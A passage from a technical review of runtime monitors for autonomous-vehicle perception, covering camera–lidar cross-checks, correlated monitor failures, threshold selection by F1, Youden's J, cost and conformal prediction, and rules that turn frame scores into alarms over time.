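Adding the three further modules raises the AUROC by 0.055 on the highway and 0.013 at the intersection. Reading five frames instead of one raises it by about as much. Cheng and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences, so the smaller ones could be noise, including the slight drop from adding prediction to perception at the intersection.

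More labelled data also improved detection as much as more signals did. EvoEye's other component uses six hours of simulation to find drives on which the monitor makes mistakes, then retrains the monitor on them. This raised the share of frames caught from 48.9% to 56.4% on the highway and from 64.8% to 75.0% at the intersection, without any new input. Retraining on six hours of randomly chosen drives instead lowered the highway share to 42.6% and raised the intersection share to 69.5%. A designer with a limited budget may gain more from training on well-chosen failures than from adding another score.

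False alarms remain a problem. FusionMonitor rejected about 7% of safe frames on the highway and 5% at the intersection. Its reported precision implies at least one alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs that ended without a collision, and in 26 of the 33 such runs at the intersection. Time to collision did no better at the intersection, where it raised an alarm in every run.

Results from robotics also show modest gains. *ReAP* (2026) combines a monitor that detects signs of failure with one that predicts the consequences of the robot's next actions, and raises an alarm if either monitor does. The pair was scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs accepted. It scored 0.713 at folding cloth and 0.900 at stacking plates, compared with 0.688 and 0.893 for the best of six other monitors. At picking up cubes, it tied with the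 best at 0.800.

### Comparing camera and lidar

A second sensor is the most independent source of information that a vehicle is likely to carry. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses two sensors and was run in a Volkswagen ID.3. One network finds objects in the camera image and another finds them in the lidar points. The monitor compares the class, distance and size of the objects, but only in a zone around the car that grows with the car's speed and braking distance. This avoids alarms about distant objects that don't yet matter. A separate anomaly monitor checks the camera image for anything unlike the training data.

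In a car park test, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the vehicle's path. The camera network labelled it a truck, while the lidar network found no vehicle. When the box entered the zone, this disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In another scene, a person lay on the road, a posture absent from the training data, and the anomaly monitor stopped the car. After the camera network was retrained on the recording, it recognised the person and the anomaly monitor no longer reacted.

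These scenes show that both monitors can run in a real car and trigger a stop. Aslam and colleagues tested each monitor separately and reported no detection or false alarm rates, so the scenes don't show whether two monitors detect more failures than one. They also haven't yet tested the planned switch to a simpler perception system that doesn't use neural networks. With only two networks, a disagreement shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. The full design relies on a majority vote among several networks.

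The comparison does not detect a failure when both networks miss the same object. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) gives the full algorithm for an earlier version, used on a model car. It returns "consistent" if both lists of objects are empty, which is correct on an empty road but also happens when both networks miss the same pedestrian.

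In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset and checked which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last column is the share of objects that both would miss if their misses were independent, calculated from each detector's miss rate.

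| Distance | Both find it | Only camera | Only lidar | Neither | Neither, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 30.2% | 7.7% | 26.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Within 10 metres, the camera detector missed 18.7% of the objects, and the lidar detector found 72% of those. This is good evidence for the second premise, and it concerns missed objects, which most other scores detect poorly. But comparing the two detectors can't reveal the 5.2% of nearby objects that both missed, which is almost twice as many as expected if they missed objects independently. Over all distances, the lidar detector found only 42% of the objects the camera detector missed.

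The absolute figures depend on the detectors and on the definition of a miss. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found if the predicted and true boxes, seen from above, overlapped by more than 0.3, so some of the misses are objects whose predicted boxes were slightly out of place. Stronger detectors would together miss fewer objects.

The two detectors also disagreed on 24% of the objects within 10 metres, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every disagreement would sound almost constantly on a busy street. To reduce these alarms, it would have to require disagreement over several frames or ignore objects outside the vehicle's path, and either choice would miss some real failures.

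### Why scores fail together

Scores fail together when they depend on the same thing. Softmax and energy scores, for example, are both computed from the same logits. An autoencoder and an ensemble may use separate networks, but a smear on the lens affects the image they all receive. Networks with separate cameras may still share training data that contains nobody lying on the road. A distant pedestrian behind a parked car produces few pixels and few lidar points, which probably explains many of the joint misses that Cao and colleagues found.

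Shared causes can also lie outside the perception system. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists common causes among the objections that a safety argument for a monitor must address. Its examples include reliance on the same GPS and sensors that perform poorly in the same situations. The runway ODD monitor would lose its independence if the landing system also used GPS to determine where to look for the runway.

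*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reviews faults in cameras, lidar and radar and sorts them by cause. Heat, for example, can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar, so a comparison between them may miss the fault. With a timing error between two sensors, the objects they detect no longer line up, even though both sensors work. Most existing studies test one sensor or one kind of fault at a time. Possenti and colleagues have published software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded data and labels every affected frame. A designer could use it to disturb several sensors at once and see which scores still react.

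Engineers have long known that backup components help only as far as their failures differ. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls the correlation between failures the key factor in the benefit of diverse components, and cites a NASA-funded software experiment from 1986. If two components fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their failures have a correlation of ρ, then:

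probability that both fail = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between the errors of networks that classify small images. Even networks with different architectures, trained separately on separate data, had a correlation close to 0.60. If two such networks are each wrong on 5% of images, both are wrong on about 3.1%, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The second network then removes about 38% of the first one's errors instead of 95%.

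Gottschalk and colleagues could train the networks to have uncorrelated errors, but this made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively but did not make the errors independent. Errors from different sensors were also partly correlated in the driving data of Cao and colleagues. Their counts imply a correlation of about 0.16 between camera and lidar misses within 10 metres, and 0.40 over all distances, where many objects are hard for both sensors to detect.

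The formula also applies to monitors. In the earlier example of two monitors joined by an OR rule, a correlation of 0.60 between their misses would reduce the share of failures caught from 84% to 70%. Correlation between their false alarms is less of a problem, because two alarms on the same correct prediction count as only one false alarm. The best pair for an OR rule would therefore raise false alarms on the same frames but miss different failures.

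An attacker who knows which scores a monitor uses may be able to defeat them all at once, even if the scores would otherwise have no shared cause of failure.

### Measuring what a new score adds

A high AUROC for a new score is weak evidence that a monitor needs it. VAD's internal values reached an AUROC of 0.868 but added nothing measurable. A designer has to measure what a new score adds once the others are known, and Advani and colleagues propose a way to do this.

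The designer begins with the strongest monitor that the existing scores allow, including ones that take little computation, such as the vehicle's speed and the planned path, because almost any addition to a weak monitor looks useful. The designer then adds the new score, trains the larger monitor in the same way, and tests both monitors on the same frames. The result is the difference in their performance, with an interval. To calculate the interval, the designer draws whole drives at random from the test set, with repeats, and recomputes the difference each time. Advani and colleagues did this 2,000 times for LaneSegNet. Drawing single frames instead would make the interval too narrow.

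The designer should repeat the comparison within each type of driving. When Advani and colleagues defined failure as a planned path heading more than 10 degrees away from the human's, the driving command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795. The command indicates whether the car is about to turn, and these failures are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths, every monitor they tried performed close to chance. A new score could also appear to detect failures when it only indicates that the car is at a junction.

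For an OR rule, the designer can start by calculating what share of the predictions that only the new score rejects are failures. If this share is no higher than the share of failures among all the predictions that the existing monitor accepts, the new score does no better than rejecting at random. The runway image monitor fails this test on ordinary images, where both shares are 17.6%.

A score that passes still has to outperform the simplest alternative, which is lowering the existing monitor's threshold. The designer lowers the threshold until the monitor raises as many extra false alarms as the new score would. If the monitor then catches as many extra failures as the new score, the vehicle doesn't need it.

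A comparison between several scores and one holds only for the kinds of failure in the test data. Ordinary recordings may contain no images from a defocused camera, for instance, and a score meant to catch that fault will then seem worthless. In the runway experiment, the image monitor added nothing on ordinary images but rejected every image with medium defocus blur, on which the detector was wrong 42% of the time. A designer therefore needs to run the comparison separately for ordinary driving and for each fault the new score is meant to catch. Both comparisons need to count the false alarms from ordinary driving, because the vehicle will spend nearly all of its time in those conditions.

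## Setting the thresholds

Most of the comparisons so far used AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds. A monitor in a vehicle has to use one threshold, and a bad choice can make it perform poorly even if its score ranks failures well.

For example, in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance to monitor a classifier of small photographs, some of which had adversarial changes. The AUROC was 0.848. Across six sensible ways of choosing the threshold, the detection rate ranged from 61% to 97% and the false alarm rate from 16% to 45%.

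Yatbaz and colleagues trained their best lidar monitor on driving data three times, from different random starting values. The AUROC hardly changed, averaging 0.704 with a standard deviation of 0.003. But with the threshold fixed at a predicted failure probability of 0.5, the detection rate varied much more, averaging 66% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A designer who retrains a monitor therefore has to set its threshold again, even if the AUROC stays the same.

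### Searching for the best cut

The usual method is to try every threshold on a calibration set, which is labelled data kept apart from training and final testing:

1. Run the model and the monitor on the calibration set, and mark each prediction as right or wrong.
2. Sort the predictions by score.
3. Choose a measure of how good a threshold is.
4. Calculate the measure for a cut at each position in the sorted list, including cuts that reject everything or nothing.
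5. Set the threshold at the cut with the best value.

A set of 10,000 predictions has at most 10,001 possible cuts, so the search takes a computer almost no time. The difficult part is the choice of measure. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the common ones are:

- F1 = 2 × failures caught / (2 × failures caught + failures missed + false alarms)
- geometric mean = √(*d* × (1 − *f*))
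- Youden's J = *d* − *f*
- 95% acceptance: the lowest threshold at which the monitor still accepts 95% of correct predictions
- cost = *C* × failures missed + false alarms, where *C* is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss

(Papers often call the detection rate recall, and 1 − *f* specificity. F1 is an average of recall and precision, the share of alarms that are right.)

The table applies five hypothetical thresholds to the running example of 200 failures and 9,800 correct predictions. Bold marks the best value in each column.

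| Failures caught | False alarms | F1 | Geometric mean | Youden's J | Cost, *C* = 20 | Cost, *C* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 49 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2,849 | 14,049 |
| 90 | 147 | **0.41** | 0.67 | 0.44 | 2,347 | 11,147 |
| 120 | 490 | 0.30 | 0.75 | **0.55** | **2,090** | 8,490 |
| 148 | 1,960 | 0.13 | **0.77** | 0.54 | 3,000 | 7,160 |
| 190 | 4,900 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 5,100 | **5,900** |

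The 95% rule selects the third row. So, depending on the measure, the same score can give a monitor that misses more than half of the failures or one that rejects half of the correct predictions.

F1 depends on how common failures are in the calibration set. Here they are rare, so lowering the threshold quickly produces more false alarms than caught failures, and F1 is highest at a high threshold. If 80% of the calibration predictions were failures, a monitor that rejected every prediction would have an F1 of 0.89, which few real monitors could beat.

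F3, a variant of F1, gives recall more weight, and this can change which monitor looks best. In the simulator tests of Grewal and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout had higher recall than the autoencoder but much lower precision. Monte Carlo dropout had an average F3 score of 0.76, and the autoencoder had 0.75. F1, calculated from their average precision and recall, would put the autoencoder well ahead, at 0.68 against 0.53.

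Youden's J and the geometric mean don't depend on how common failures are. That makes them more stable, but it also hides a judgement about how serious a miss is compared with a false alarm. J gives equal weight to one percentage point of detection and one percentage point of false alarms. In the running example, a point of detection is two failures and a point of false alarms is 98 correct predictions, so J gives one miss the same weight as 49 false alarms. On the runway images, where the detector was wrong about 20% of the time, it gives one miss the same weight as about four. A designer who uses J accepts these weightings, probably without having calculated them.

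Explicit costs bring the judgement into the open. With the figures that Dario and colleagues published for ordinary runway images, the cost per image is *C* × residual hazard + availability cost. Using no monitor gives a residual hazard of 0.202 and an availability cost of zero. Rejecting every image gives zero and 0.798. The cheapest option then depends on *C*:

| One miss is as bad as | Cheapest option |
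|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.7 false alarms | No monitor |
| 1.7 to 3.9 | Error monitor |
| 3.9 to 4.7 | ODD and error monitors |
| More than 4.7 | Rejecting every image |

Most people would consider a wrongly located runway much worse than five false alarms, and by this measure they should reject every image. The formula is too simple, though, because it gives every false alarm the same weight. A few scattered rejections do little harm if the aircraft can wait for the next image, but rejecting every image leaves the aircraft without the system. A more realistic approach is often to limit the false alarm rate and catch as many failures as possible within that limit.

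### Which failures belong in the calibration set

A search finds the threshold that works best for the failures in the calibration set, but a vehicle may encounter different failures. Dang and colleagues studied how much this matters. They built 24 monitors by combining three sets of small images, two network designs and four scores (softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box). They tested each monitor against nine threats: three sets of images with new classes, three alterations (brightening, pixelation and blur) and three kinds of adversarial attack.

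Each monitor had four calibration sets for each threat. One contained only ordinary images. The others added images of the threat being tested, images of the eight other threats, or images of all nine. Every test used new images, both ordinary ones and ones of the threat being tested. A failure was a wrong classification. The classifiers misclassified 7% to 27% of ordinary images, so even the calibration set with only ordinary images contained some failures.

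Dang and colleagues first searched for the threshold with the best F1. In 116 of the 864 runs, that threshold rejected every test image. They attribute this to the unequal numbers of right and wrong predictions in the calibration sets. The sets with many threats contained far more wrong predictions. To fix this, they tried repeating examples from the smaller group until wrong predictions made up 40% to 60% of the set, and then using F1. They also tried replacing F1 with the geometric mean. Across the tests, rebalanced F1 caught more wrong predictions, while the geometric mean raised fewer false alarms.

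Both remedies balanced false alarms and missed failures better than the 95% rule, which is common in research on these scores. The 95% rule raised fewer false alarms but missed more failures. This is expected because the test sets contained many failures and the rule does not take failures into account.

Calibrating the thresholds on ordinary images plus the tested threat worked better than calibrating on any of the other three sets, with either measure, but it requires knowing the threat in advance. When the set already included the eight other threats, adding the tested one made no significant difference because its images were a small part of the total.

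Adding unrelated threats to the ordinary images improved results when the search used rebalanced F1 and worsened them when it used the geometric mean. Dang and colleagues then compared the better set of images for each metric: ordinary images alone for the geometric mean, and ordinary images plus unrelated threats for rebalanced F1. The first combination had better geometric means in the final tests, and F1 did not differ significantly. Dang and colleagues recommend this combination for designers who don't know what threat to expect.

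The example with an AUROC of 0.848 shows how unrelated threats can mislead the search. Each cell gives the detection rate and false alarm rate.

| Calibration set | Rebalanced F1 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 97%, 45% | 91%, 32% |
| Ordinary images and the same attack | 91%, 32% | 88%, 29% |
| Ordinary images and eight other threats | 94%, 35% | 61%, 16% |

The other threats included altered images that the classifier still got right, many of them with high scores. Setting the threshold by the geometric mean raised it to avoid rejecting these images, and the monitor then missed 39% of the failures in the test. The threats also included subtle changes that caused errors without raising the score much, and setting the threshold by F1 lowered it to catch those errors.

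The experiment has limits as a guide for vehicles. It used image classifiers, and its statistical tests compare the methods' rankings in 216 cases, so they show that one method usually performs better but not by how much. The threats were also very different from each other. Dang and colleagues suggest that adding only threats similar to the expected one, such as several kinds of bad weather, might work better, but they did not test this.

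### Threshold choices in driving

Several driving studies have tested a narrower question, how a monitor behaves as its threshold moves. For the lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues, the trade-off is steep throughout:

| Missed-object frames caught | Correct frames rejected | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 0.26 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
| 90% | 64% | 0.26 |
| 95% | 76% | 0.19 |

Choosing by J would give the second of these four thresholds, which rejects half of the correct frames. No measure can find a good threshold if the score doesn't separate failures from correct frames well enough, and every version of the monitor had to reject more than 90% of the correct frames to catch 99% of the failures.

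Advani and colleagues also used J to set the thresholds for three novelty scores. They did this on a tenth of the training data, which came from different recordings than the rest, and didn't change the thresholds before the final test. On LaneSegNet, the three monitors flagged 50%, 29% and 16% of the test frames, although all were meant to detect the same failures. Setting thresholds with J doesn't let the designer directly control how often each monitor raises an alarm.

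Yu and colleagues used a score with only five levels. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how well a driving model's written explanation matched its planned path, and a low rating was suspicious. With Opus 5.5 as the judge and information about the lanes included, the results were:

| Ratings rejected | Mismatches caught | Alarms that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 88% | 0.41 |
| 1 and 2 | 81% | 84% | 0.82 |
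| 1 to 3 | 96% | 60% | 0.74 |
| 1 to 4 | 100% | 34% | 0.50 |

Rejecting ratings of 1 and 2 gives the highest F1. Rejecting 3 as well catches four more of the 26 mismatches but adds about 13 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if one miss is worse than about three false alarms. The designer can't set a threshold between these two options because the rating scale has so few levels.

These studies count frames or predictions, but a threshold can affect the drive differently. *AutoAgent0* (2026) varied the threshold of a verifier that checks a driving system's proposed plans in simulation and starts a recovery when it rejects one. A higher threshold makes the verifier stricter. The counts below are for 34 routes.

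| Threshold | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 71% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 85% |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 82% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76% |

The strictest of these settings had the fewest collisions, but a quarter of the routes timed out. It would be a better choice than 0.43 if one collision were worse than six timeouts. The increase from two collisions at 0.43 to five at 0.45 is probably mostly chance, since there is no obvious reason for a slightly stricter verifier to cause crashes. The best setting on these 34 routes may therefore not be the best on other routes.

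### Thresholds from ordinary driving

Because failures are scarce and data from ordinary driving is plentiful, many designers choose an acceptable false alarm rate and set the threshold to meet it using only correct predictions.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) sets the threshold by fitting a gamma distribution to an autoencoder's reconstruction errors on normal drives. The threshold is the value that errors from this distribution exceed with a chosen probability, which is the false alarm rate. In the paper's example, the distribution has a shape of 15 and a scale of 392, so the average error is 15 × 392 = 5,880. A false alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 9,975.

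A fitted curve can give a threshold for very low false alarm rates. Grewal and colleagues tried expected rates from 5% down to 0.001%. Setting a threshold for the lowest rate by counting would require a very large number of normal scores. With fewer scores, the threshold depends on whether the curve has the right shape far beyond most of the data. The most useful setting was 0.1% for ensembles and 1% for dropout and the autoencoder, and dropout got worse at stricter settings. *DeepGuard* (2021), which also monitors driving with autoencoders, reports that a setting of 1% detected almost nothing and that 5% worked better.

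Conformal prediction avoids the curve and uses only the order of the scores. For a false alarm rate of at most α, the designer sorts the scores of *n* correct predictions and sets the threshold at the *k*-th smallest, where

*k* = (1 − α) × (*n* + 1), rounded up

With *n* = 999 and α = 0.05, *k* is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, and the monitor rejects any prediction whose score is above the 950th smallest score.

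If a new correct prediction comes from the same kind of driving as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when they are all ranked by score. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top 50, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score, even one that doesn't help detect unreliable predictions.

If the set of correct predictions is too small, none of its scores can serve as a threshold with the guarantee. With 18 correct predictions and α = 0.05, for example, *k* is 19, but there is no 19th score, so the only threshold that keeps the guarantee is one that never triggers an alarm.

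The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have collected. The true false alarm rate for any one set will be somewhat higher or lower. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points with 999 independent calibration predictions and about 2.2 with 99. Magesh and colleagues give a guarantee that accounts for the particular calibration set in use.

### Guaranteeing the detection rate instead

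A threshold set from correct predictions limits false alarms and promises nothing about misses. To limit misses, the designer has to calibrate on failures. If β is the highest acceptable probability of missing a failure, the threshold is the *j*-th smallest failure score, where

*j* = β × (*n* + 1), rounded down

and the monitor rejects every prediction that scores at least that high. With the 200 failures of the running example and β = 0.05, *j* is 10. If the failures were independent, a new one of the same kind would score below the tenth smallest with a probability of 10/201, or just under 5%.

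Luo, Zhao and colleagues used this approach in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) for a system that warns a driver when another vehicle is about to come too close. The score came from a network's forecast of where the other vehicle would go. A target miss rate of 5% requires at least 19 dangerous cases for calibration, and they recommend about 30 to keep false alarms low. The average miss rates on two sets of recorded drives were within one or two percentage points of the target, with 50 to 70 dangerous cases used for calibration. On nuScenes, one of the two sets, fewer than 1% of safe cases caused a warning.

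That low false alarm rate came from a good score, not from the guarantee. In a second experiment, on a robot that picks up objects, Luo and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but the system raised an alarm for at least 90% of the successful grasps. With the real score, the false alarm rate was 11% at a miss rate of 5%, and 4% at a miss rate of 10%.

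In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) monitored whether a simulated car-like robot had reached its goal, using the distance between its current camera view and a picture of the goal. The threshold with the best F1 recognised 83% of the moments at the goal, and 87% of its detections were right. A conformal threshold recognised 93% of those moments, but only 79% of its detections were right.

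A threshold can guarantee both rates at once only if the score separates failures from correct predictions well enough. The score of Yatbaz and colleagues' lidar monitor does not, so no method of setting its threshold can guarantee both rates.

### When the guarantee fails

The ranking argument assumes that a new prediction's score is equally likely to take any place among the calibration scores. Neighbouring video frames break this assumption. At ten frames per second, 999 calibration frames can come from 100 seconds on one sunny street. A frame from another street may then score higher than all of them even if nothing is wrong.

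One remedy is to take a single random example from each drive, as Luo and colleagues did with their recorded scenes. In the formula, *n* is then the number of drives. Another is to use one summary per drive. Kapoor and colleagues took the largest distance at which each calibration run still counted as being at the goal, so that their threshold covered whole runs. The equivalent for false alarms is to record the highest score among each drive's correct predictions. With 999 drives and α = 0.05, setting the threshold at the 950th smallest of these scores gives a monitor that raises a false alarm in at most 5% of drives. This limit is much more useful to a passenger than a limit of 5% of frames, but it requires a higher threshold, so the monitor catches fewer failures.

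Even with independent drives, the guarantee is only an average over driving conditions. Suppose a tenth of the calibration drives are in fog. A monitor could reject 1% of correct predictions in clear weather and 41% in fog, and still reject only 5% overall. If the car is then driven mostly in fog, the overall rate rises towards 41%. The designer can calibrate separately for fog and clear weather, but then needs enough drives of each kind, and the car must detect fog reliably to apply the right threshold.

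Thresholds set from failures have the same weakness, and it is more serious because nobody has a representative collection of future failures. Their one advantage is that they don't depend on how often failures happen, because they are calculated from failures alone. They still require new failures to resemble the old ones.

Luo and colleagues also point out that dependence between misses matters more to a fleet than to a single driver. The guarantee limits the probability of missing each dangerous case, but it does not make the misses independent. A driver may meet only one such case in years, while a company with thousands of cars might see many misses on the same foggy morning. Luo and colleagues consider this unlikely because the miss rate varied little over 100 random splits of their data. With a target of 6%, however, the variance they report corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7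 percentage points, more than half the target.

### Dividing a false alarm budget

With several scores, the designer needs a threshold for each, and under an OR rule their false alarms add up. The simplest solution is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate between the scores. For two scores and a total of 5%, each gets 2.5%. With 999 correct predictions, *k* is 0.975 × 1,000 = 975 for both, so the monitor rejects a prediction if either score is above its 975th smallest value among those correct predictions.

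This is Bonferroni's rule for pooled p-values, expressed as thresholds, so the total can't exceed 5% however the scores depend on each other.

The shares need not be equal. A designer who trusts an ensemble more than a check on image brightness could give the ensemble 4% and the brightness check 1%, which puts their thresholds at the 960th and 990th smallest values. The guarantee still holds if the designer decides the shares before looking at the calibration data.

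An AND rule raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds. Its false alarm rate is therefore no higher than that of either score alone, but it misses a failure if either score misses it. To guarantee the rule's detection rate, a designer has to divide the permitted miss rate between the two scores, rather than the permitted false alarm rate.

### Searching for several thresholds together

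Dividing the false-alarm budget among the scores limits false alarms but may not give the thresholds that catch the most failures. A joint search tries many combinations of thresholds, discards those with too many false alarms and keeps the one with the highest detection rate. With 100 candidate values per score, there are 10,000 combinations for two scores and a million for three.

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of search for monitors with several adjustable settings. A user can ask, for example, for the settings that detect the most blurry images while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. The tool tries settings at random, on a regular grid or by following the direction of improvement, and tests the result on separate data. For two goals, it also draws the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which improving one result would worsen the other.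 Before choosing a limit, the designer can see how much each further reduction in false alarms would worsen detection.

The more pairs the designer tries, the more likely it is that one meets the limit by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the calculation. If each of 20 bad settings has an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

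*Learn then Test* (2021) deals with this by treating each combination of thresholds as a hypothesis to test. The hypothesis is that the combination's true false alarm rate is at or above the limit α, and the designer may use the combination only if the data reject it. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a p-value for this test that works for any number of thresholds. If the observed rate *r* on *m* independent correct predictions is below α, then

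p-value = exp(−2*m* × (α − *r*)²)

With 2,000 correct predictions, a limit of 5% and an observed rate of 2%, the p-value is exp(−3.6) = 0.027. If the designer accepts a 10% risk of approving a bad combination, this one passes when it is the only one in the test. How strict the test has to be for a larger search depends on the method:

| Search | Required p-value | Highest observed false alarm rate that passes |
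|---|---|---|
| One pair, chosen in advance | 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 100 pairs in a fixed order, stopping at the first that fails | 0.1 | 2.6% |
| 10 fixed orders of 10 pairs each | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| 100 pairs, with Bonferroni's correction | 0.001 | 0.8% |

Testing in a fixed order requires no correction for the number of pairs tested, but the designer must choose the order without using the test data, for instance from the strictest pair to the loosest. If an early pair fails by chance, the search ends before reaching the better ones. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024) uses the compromise in the third row for a robot with two adjustable settings, starting from several points on a coarse grid.

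The same tests can enforce several limits at once. In an experiment with small photographs, *Learn then Test* set one threshold for rejecting unfamiliar images and another for how many possible labels to return for the rest. The classifier had to reject at most 5% of ordinary images, and the returned labels had to include the right one for 99% of the images it accepted. The method allowed a 10% chance that the chosen thresholds would break at least one of these limits. The chosen pairs of thresholds met both. A vehicle monitor could limit false alarms and misses in the same way, although the test for misses would need data on many independent failures.

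### Keeping the data separate

Designers usually choose scores and combination rules as well as thresholds. If they make these choices using the same data as the final result, that result is biased upward. Suppose 20 rules all have a true detection rate of 60%, and the designer tests them on 200 independent failures. If the rules' results vary independently, the best rule will appear to catch about 66%. If the 200 failures come from only ten incidents, and each rule catches either all or none of the failures in an incident, the best will appear to catch about 87%. The effect would be smaller for similar rules, because they would tend to catch and miss the same failures.

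A conformal threshold doesn't correct this. Its guarantee holds only if the designer chooses the scores and the rule for combining them without using the calibration set. If the designer picks the rule that raised the fewest alarms on the 999 correct predictions, those predictions are no longer typical of new ones, and the actual false alarm rate will tend to be above 5%.

The remedy is to use different drives for each step. Because failures are rare, it makes sense to use most of them to train and compare the rules. The designer can then set the final thresholds on correct predictions from new drives, which are easy to collect, and keep the remaining failures, along with other ordinary drives, for one final test. If the designer changes a threshold because of that test, they need new drives to test it.

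## Turning frame-by-frame scores into an alarm in time

A threshold that rarely causes a false alarm on a single frame can still cause far too many over an hour of driving. At 10 frames per second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% per frame means about 360 false alarms an hour. A driver would soon ignore such a monitor, and a car that braked at each alarm would be unusable.

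The usual solution is to raise an alarm only when the scores of several frames cross the threshold. If the rule requires three such frames in a row, the probability that three given correct frames trigger it is 0.01³, or one in a million, which works out to about one false alarm every 28 hours. But this calculation assumes that frames are independent, which they are not, and the rule delays every true alarm by at least two frames.

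### Counting suspicious frames

A more flexible rule raises an alarm when at least *k* of the last *n* frames are flagged. The table compares several such rules for a monitor that flags 1% of correct frames and 60% of failure frames, again as if frames were independent.

| Alarm rule | False alarms | Average frames until a true alarm | Failures caught within one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any suspicious frame | 360 an hour | 1.7 | Over 99% |
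| 2 in a row | 3.6 an hour | 4.4 | 95% |
| 3 in a row | One in 28 hours | 9.1 | 70% |
| 3 of the last 5 | One in 5 hours | 5.5 | 93% |
| 4 of the last 10 | One in 35 hours | 6.7 | 95% |

Requiring three flagged frames in a row before raising an alarm is a poor choice here, because a single unflagged frame restarts the count, and that happens often with a detection rate of 60%. Requiring four flagged frames out of the last ten gives fewer false alarms and catches far more failures within a second.

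In practice, false alarms come in bursts, because low sun or an odd-looking building stays in view for many frames. Suppose the 360 suspicious frames in an hour come in bursts of 20. Then there are 18 bursts, each lasting two seconds, and every rule in the table raises an alarm for all of them. Requiring three in a row gives 18 false alarms an hour, 500 times the 0.036 calculated for independent frames. To find out where a real monitor lies between these extremes, a designer has to run the complete rule on recorded drives and count the alarms per hour.

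Detections can depend on each other in the same way. A detection rate of 60% could mean that the monitor flags 60% of the frames in every failure, or that it flags every frame in 60% of the failures and none in the rest. In the second case, waiting for more frames will not help the monitor detect the other 40% of failures.

Using separate thresholds to start and end an alarm reduces the repeated alarms that occur when scores fluctuate around one threshold. If the only threshold is 0.70 and the scores are 0.72, 0.68, 0.71, 0.66 and 0.73, the monitor raises three alarms in half a second. If the alarm starts at 0.70 but ends only when the score falls below 0.50, there is one continuous alarm. The lower threshold doesn't delay the start of the alarm, but it keeps the vehicle in its cautious state for longer, which reduces its availability.

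### Adding up the evidence

Counting ignores how suspicious each frame is. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) uses the size of the score:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score − *m*)

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit *h*. The constant *m* lies between the average score in ordinary driving and the average during failures. With *m* = 0.4 and *h* = 1, the scores 0.30, 0.60, 0.65, 0.50, 0.68 and 0.60 give sums of 0, 0.20, 0.45, 0.55, 0.83 and 1.03, so the monitor raises the alarm on the sixth frame. No score reached 0.70, so a counting rule with that threshold would not have raised an alarm. Higher scores shorten the delay, and a run of scores at 1.0 would have triggered the alarm in two frames.

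When frames are independent and the designer knows how scores are distributed before and after the change, a version of this rule is provably optimal. No other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter average delay in the worst case. A vehicle's designer rarely knows the distribution after the change. The choice of *m* also matters a great deal, because small persistent differences add up. If ordinary scores average 0.45 in a new city, the sum grows by 0.05 per frame and the monitor raises a false alarm about every two seconds.

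A conformal martingale does something similar with p-values, so it doesn't need a model of what failures look like. It keeps a running product that starts at 1. One simple version multiplies it at each frame by

0.5 / √(p-value)

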